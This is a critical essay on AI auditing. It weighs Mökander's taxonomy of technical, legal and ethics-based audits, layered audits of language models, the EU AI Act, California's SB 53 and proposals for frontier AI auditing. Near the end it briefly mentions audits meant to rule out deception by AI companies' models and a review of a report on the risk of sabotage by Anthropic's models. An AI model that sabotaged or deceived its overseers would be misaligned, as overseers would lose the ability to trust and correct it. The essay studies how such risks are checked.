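Critics fear that a weak audit can be worse than none. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) argue that the word "audit" is too ambiguous, standards are inadequate and the field needs more independent auditors. Unless these problems are fixed, auditing may become "audit washing", which makes a company look accountable when it isn't. They consider it fanciful, at this stage, to expect audits of algorithms to work like established financial audits.

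Mökander has a similar worry about "ethics bluewashing", in which companies make unsupported claims to seem more ethical than they are. He thinks audits can reduce it because an auditor can check the claims, but he admits that the lack of standard reporting formats leaves room for it. He proposes that anyone who announces an audit should also explain how the auditors did it, what their method's limitations were, and how much confidence the results deserve. If companies did this, it would address much of Goodman and Trehu's concern, but AstraZeneca could not have done it fully without revealing its auditor's trade secret.

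Mona Sloane argued in 2021 that existing audits were toothless and could do harm by making dangerous systems look legitimate, and she called for standards. Mökander took the objection seriously, though he thought both sides of the argument lacked evidence. He comes close to agreeing with her in the conclusion of his thesis. Having watched an audit from the inside, he fears that researchers have overstated the merits of ethics-based auditing, and that this may lend unjustified legitimacy to procedures that provide only a false sense of security.

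Another critic, Alex Engler, pointed out that unless a law compels it, a company can refuse to show auditors its data and models. Mökander largely concedes this, writing that ethics-based auditing is infeasible without either legal compulsion or the company's cooperation. That claim is too strong for adversarial audits, since outsiders can test the outputs of many systems without permission. But it holds for auditors who want to know how a company built its system, and the companies with the most to hide are probably the least likely to give them access.

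Luke Munn makes the harsher charge that companies adopt voluntary measures to avoid or delay regulation that society needs. Mökander's closest reply is that voluntary audits are compatible with binding law and complement it. This doesn't really meet the objection, because audits that work well with laws once they exist could still help companies delay those laws.

Most interviewees in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* named regulation as a reason for companies to commission audits, and one blamed the lack of well-defined rules for companies' failure to budget for AI ethics. If companies wanted audits mainly as a substitute for regulation, one would expect them to spend more while the rules were still vague. But a company can prepare for a law and lobby against it at the same time, so the interviews don't refute Munn.

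Mökander and Floridi want governments, rather than companies, to keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions and to authorise independent agencies to carry out ethics-based audits.

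## Are the three approaches converging?

Mökander writes that the boundaries between technical, legal and ethics-based audits are blurry, and that auditors should combine their methods. He doesn't say that the approaches are merging or that a single kind of audit will eventually replace all three. *Auditing of AI* describes the literature as it stood in 2023 and does not compare one period with another, so it could not have shown that the approaches are converging.

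### Shared evidence, separate standards

Mökander gives two reasons for thinking the three approaches overlap. Legal auditors usually need technical methods to find out what a system does, and a system often has to be lawful and technically robust before anyone would call it ethical. He concludes that it is best to see them as a "continuum".

The first reason concerns evidence, but two standards can use the same evidence and still be different standards. The hiring tool discussed earlier met its accuracy specification but fell short of the four-fifths rule on the same 2,000 decisions, which could not have happened if the technical and legal baselines had merged.

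The second reason is that preconditions work in only one direction. Even if every ethical system had to be lawful, a lawful system could still be unethical. Mökander's own examples show this. He borrows two questions from earlier researchers: did we build the system right, and did we build the right system? A woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because vetting software confused her with someone with the same name and postcode. This was a technical failure, since she, the employer and the company holding the data would all have been better off with a correct result. People objected to Clearview AI because it collected their photographs without consent, and more accurate face recognition would not have resolved that objection. Mökander thought it unclear whether Clearview had broken the law, but evident that it had violated people's expectations.

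The word "continuum" is therefore slightly misleading. It suggests a scale with intermediate points, and it's hard to say what would lie halfway between an accuracy target and a discrimination statute. An auditor who checks a system against both applies two standards, perhaps to the same data.

### Joining the methods

Mökander's detailed arguments for combining approaches are mostly about technology-oriented and process-oriented audits, and much less about the three baselines. He says the researchers who work on these two kinds of audit seldom talk to each other. In his thesis, he adds that computer scientists and social scientists tend to test systems, while systems engineers and organisation researchers tend to examine the companies that build them. He gives no citation counts to support this, so it is best read as the impression of someone who knows the literature well.

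Mökander credits Hasan and colleagues, whose article appears in his collection, with showing how broad ethical risk assessments and narrower tests for bias depend on each other. But in his thesis he calls the proposal to combine the two methods "aspirational", so by his own account even the methods were not converging in 2023. If they did converge completely, the six kinds of audit that come from pairing three baselines with two methods would shrink to three, and auditors would still have to choose between legal, technical and ethical baselines.

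### One finding, three layers

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes what a coordinated audit might look like. Large language models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. They are hard to audit because one company trains the model and many others build products on it. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the other companies may know little about how the model was trained. The article therefore proposes auditing at three layers.

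| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the developer manages risks, documents its work and assigns responsibility | Staff, internal documents and training data |
| Model | The trained model's abilities and weaknesses before release | The model and its training data |
| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and how the product affects people | Mainly the product's inputs and outputs, and public information |

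Suppose a developer trains a model on text that includes very little Nigerian English. A governance auditor reads the records of how staff collected the data and notices the gap. She can't tell from the records whether the gap matters, though she can see whether anyone was responsible for checking.

Suppose a model auditor tests a language model and finds that it misunderstands 12% of questions written in Nigerian English and 4% of those written in American English. This is a weakness in robustness, one of four properties that Mökander and colleagues suggest testing, along with performance, information security and truthfulness. It doesn't yet show unjust discrimination, which they think depends too much on context to judge at the model layer. The developer records the weakness in a model card, a document that describes what a model can and cannot do.

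A London hospital then uses the model to summarise patients' messages for its nurses. The application auditor reads the model card and asks whether the hospital tested the tool on messages from Nigerian patients. After launch, monitoring shows that summaries of these patients' messages leave out symptoms more often. The hospital reports this to the developer, which can add training data and correct the card. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has a reliable way of acting on such reports.

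The same finding has passed through every layer, but the baselines have not merged. The layers separate audits by what the auditor examines, and an application auditor may use both the law and voluntary principles as baselines. The hospital's tool could meet one baseline and fail the other. British equality law sometimes allows a practice that disadvantages one group if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. If the hospital has promised that the tool will work equally well for every patient, that promise contains no such exception.

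The layered audit causes a different problem for the taxonomy, because some of the audit's most useful work may belong to none of the three approaches. Mökander and colleagues argue that checking compliance is not enough for language models, because the standards were still immature and a single model has so many uses. They want auditors to look for risks too, by asking open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. But Mökander's definition of an audit requires a standard set in advance, and an open-ended search for risks may not have one. The definition in *Auditing large language models* drops this requirement.

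Technical tests can also involve contested ideas. To measure truthfulness, Mökander and colleagues suggest TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health and politics. They warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable on a specialised subject. Someone also has to decide what counts as a true answer, and they admit that philosophers disagree about what truth is. They suggest that auditors take the same pragmatic approach as courts, which settle disputes about truth every day without waiting for philosophers to agree. This is probably the best anyone can do, but it means that even a technical specification may depend on a judgement that engineers alone cannot make.

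The proposal is a blueprint, and the article does not report a trial of it. Mökander and colleagues leave out governance audits of the companies that build products on a model, because auditing so many companies would be impractical. So in the hospital example, nobody would routinely examine why staff had ignored the model card. The article also leaves open who should do the auditing. It lists five possibilities, from private firms paid by the developer to an international organisation funded by its member countries.

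### Five conditions for a sound audit

In the thesis, Mökander lists five conditions that an ethics-based audit should meet to be practical and effective. The article has a very similar list for AI audits in general.

1. Auditors follow a structured procedure and disclose both the method and the results.
2. They define clearly which systems the audit covers and which standard applies, in terms that they can actually check.
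3. They monitor what a system does throughout its life, because it may change after release.
4. They combine tests of the system with an examination of the organisation behind it.
5. They come from outside the company and answer to policymakers or an independent industry body.

AstraZeneca's audit met only some of these conditions. The auditors came from outside, but their firm kept the procedure secret and they did not test the company's models. Mökander credits them with challenging the confirmation bias that had kept in-house experts from recognising critical flaws, which is one reason he prefers outsiders. Another is that external auditors can lose their licences if they behave badly, but this reason is weaker because he also says that the institutions needed to oversee ethics-based audits do not exist yet.

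Mökander admits that others have defended each condition before, and he claims only that the set is useful as a whole. The set also clarifies his position on convergence, since auditors should combine their methods under the fourth condition but be explicit about the standard under the second. If an auditor blended a statute, a benchmark and a list of company values into one overall score, it would be harder to see which of them the system had failed.

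### Does the EU AI Act combine all three?

Verma and colleagues say that the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes requirements for all three kinds of audit. If they are right, the Act looks like a large step towards merging the three approaches.

The EU AI Act does contain elements of all three approaches. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, which sounds technical. It also has rules on transparency and human oversight, both of which appeared in the voluntary ethics guidelines that the EU's expert group published in 2019. But Mökander sorts audits by their baseline, and here the baseline is always a statute. An auditor who checks a system against the Act is therefore doing a legal audit, even if the work involves technical methods, such as measuring robustness, or a requirement that began as an ethics principle, such as transparency. The overlap exists mostly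 because principles have become law.

The Act comes closest to merging the approaches in its use of technical standards. Verma and colleagues explain that the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for checking compliance. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. One check could then assess both technical and legal compliance. A company might hardly notice the difference between the two baselines in practice, but they remain formally distinct because the standard is voluntary and a regulator can still find that a conforming system breaks the law.

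Ethics-based auditing stays outside this arrangement. Mökander points out that the system of auditors planned under the Act was meant for audits required by law. He also notes that the Commission encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, partly to promote ethical behaviour beyond compliance. Ethics-based auditors therefore still have work to do after the legal audit.

The Act also involves fewer independent auditors than parts of *Auditing of AI* suggest. Mökander first says that the proposed Act required third-party assessments for specific high-risk systems, but later writes as if it required them for high-risk systems generally. Verma and colleagues are similarly inconsistent. They say that notified bodies, the outside organisations that EU countries authorise to assess AI systems, are responsible for evaluating systems used in hiring, education and policing. Later they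 say that external audits are mandatory only for certain high-risk systems.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body. A company that makes a hiring tool can therefore assess it without an independent auditor. By Mökander's definition, that assessment is an audit only if the people doing it are operationally independent of those who built the tool.

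Even these checks are some way off, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An outside auditor who checks a hiring tool against those requirements today is using a standard the company has chosen to adopt early, but the same check will be a legal audit once the duties apply.

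Requirements can also move the other way. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes how Britain's Online Safety Bill originally covered content that was legal but harmful to adults, until Parliament removed those provisions after political opposition. Auditors can still check whether a platform keeps its promises about such content, but those promises remain largely voluntary. Meanwhile, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes. The border between law and ethics has moved in both directions, which is hard to describe as convergence.

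The same article also warns that traditional audit firms may impose their standard procedures on algorithm auditing and crowd out more ambitious research methods. Audits might then look similar because the same few firms were doing them, whatever the baseline. This would be an unwelcome convergence in practice, but in 2024 it was only a forecast.

### Auditing what AI companies claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Outside auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

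This combined audit keeps the standards separate, which is necessary because they cover different risks. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and with the code of practice under the EU AI Act. All of them fully covered information security, such as preventing the theft of a model. Company policies and the EU code partly covered harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but the state laws did not cover them at all. A company could therefore comply with both state laws while breaking its own promise to protect users from such dependence, and an auditor who reported only a single verdict would hide this.

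Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit.

They wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and assessed a system once, without continuous monitoring. These evaluators also paid much more attention to models than to the organisations behind them. Two and a half years after Mökander called the combination of methods aspirational, it was still mostly aspirational.

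Brundage and colleagues found some promising exceptions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and they counted this review among the first audits to reach their lowest level. Three of the paper's many co-authors were from METR, so this judgement was not entirely disinterested.

Checking whether a company's claims are true is harder to place in the taxonomy than checking whether it obeys a rule. Suppose a company says that the risk of sabotage by its models is low. Mökander's technical category is probably the nearest fit, since he counts safety as a technical property, but whether the claim is true may also depend on how well the company monitors its models. Such an audit would combine technical and organisational evidence without merging any of the baselines.

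California's SB 53 is the hardest case to classify. The law, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Several companies had already published such frameworks, but the commitments an auditor would have checked in 2024 were voluntary. California can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

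This is another voluntary commitment becoming law, but the state lets the company write much of the standard. The company can also revise its framework, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons. The framework is both a company policy and a legal baseline, so the legal and voluntary baselines have partly merged for the risks that SB 53 covers. This does not extend to other promises, such as those about emotional dependence. The law also does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the companies still largely decide how much those third parties see.
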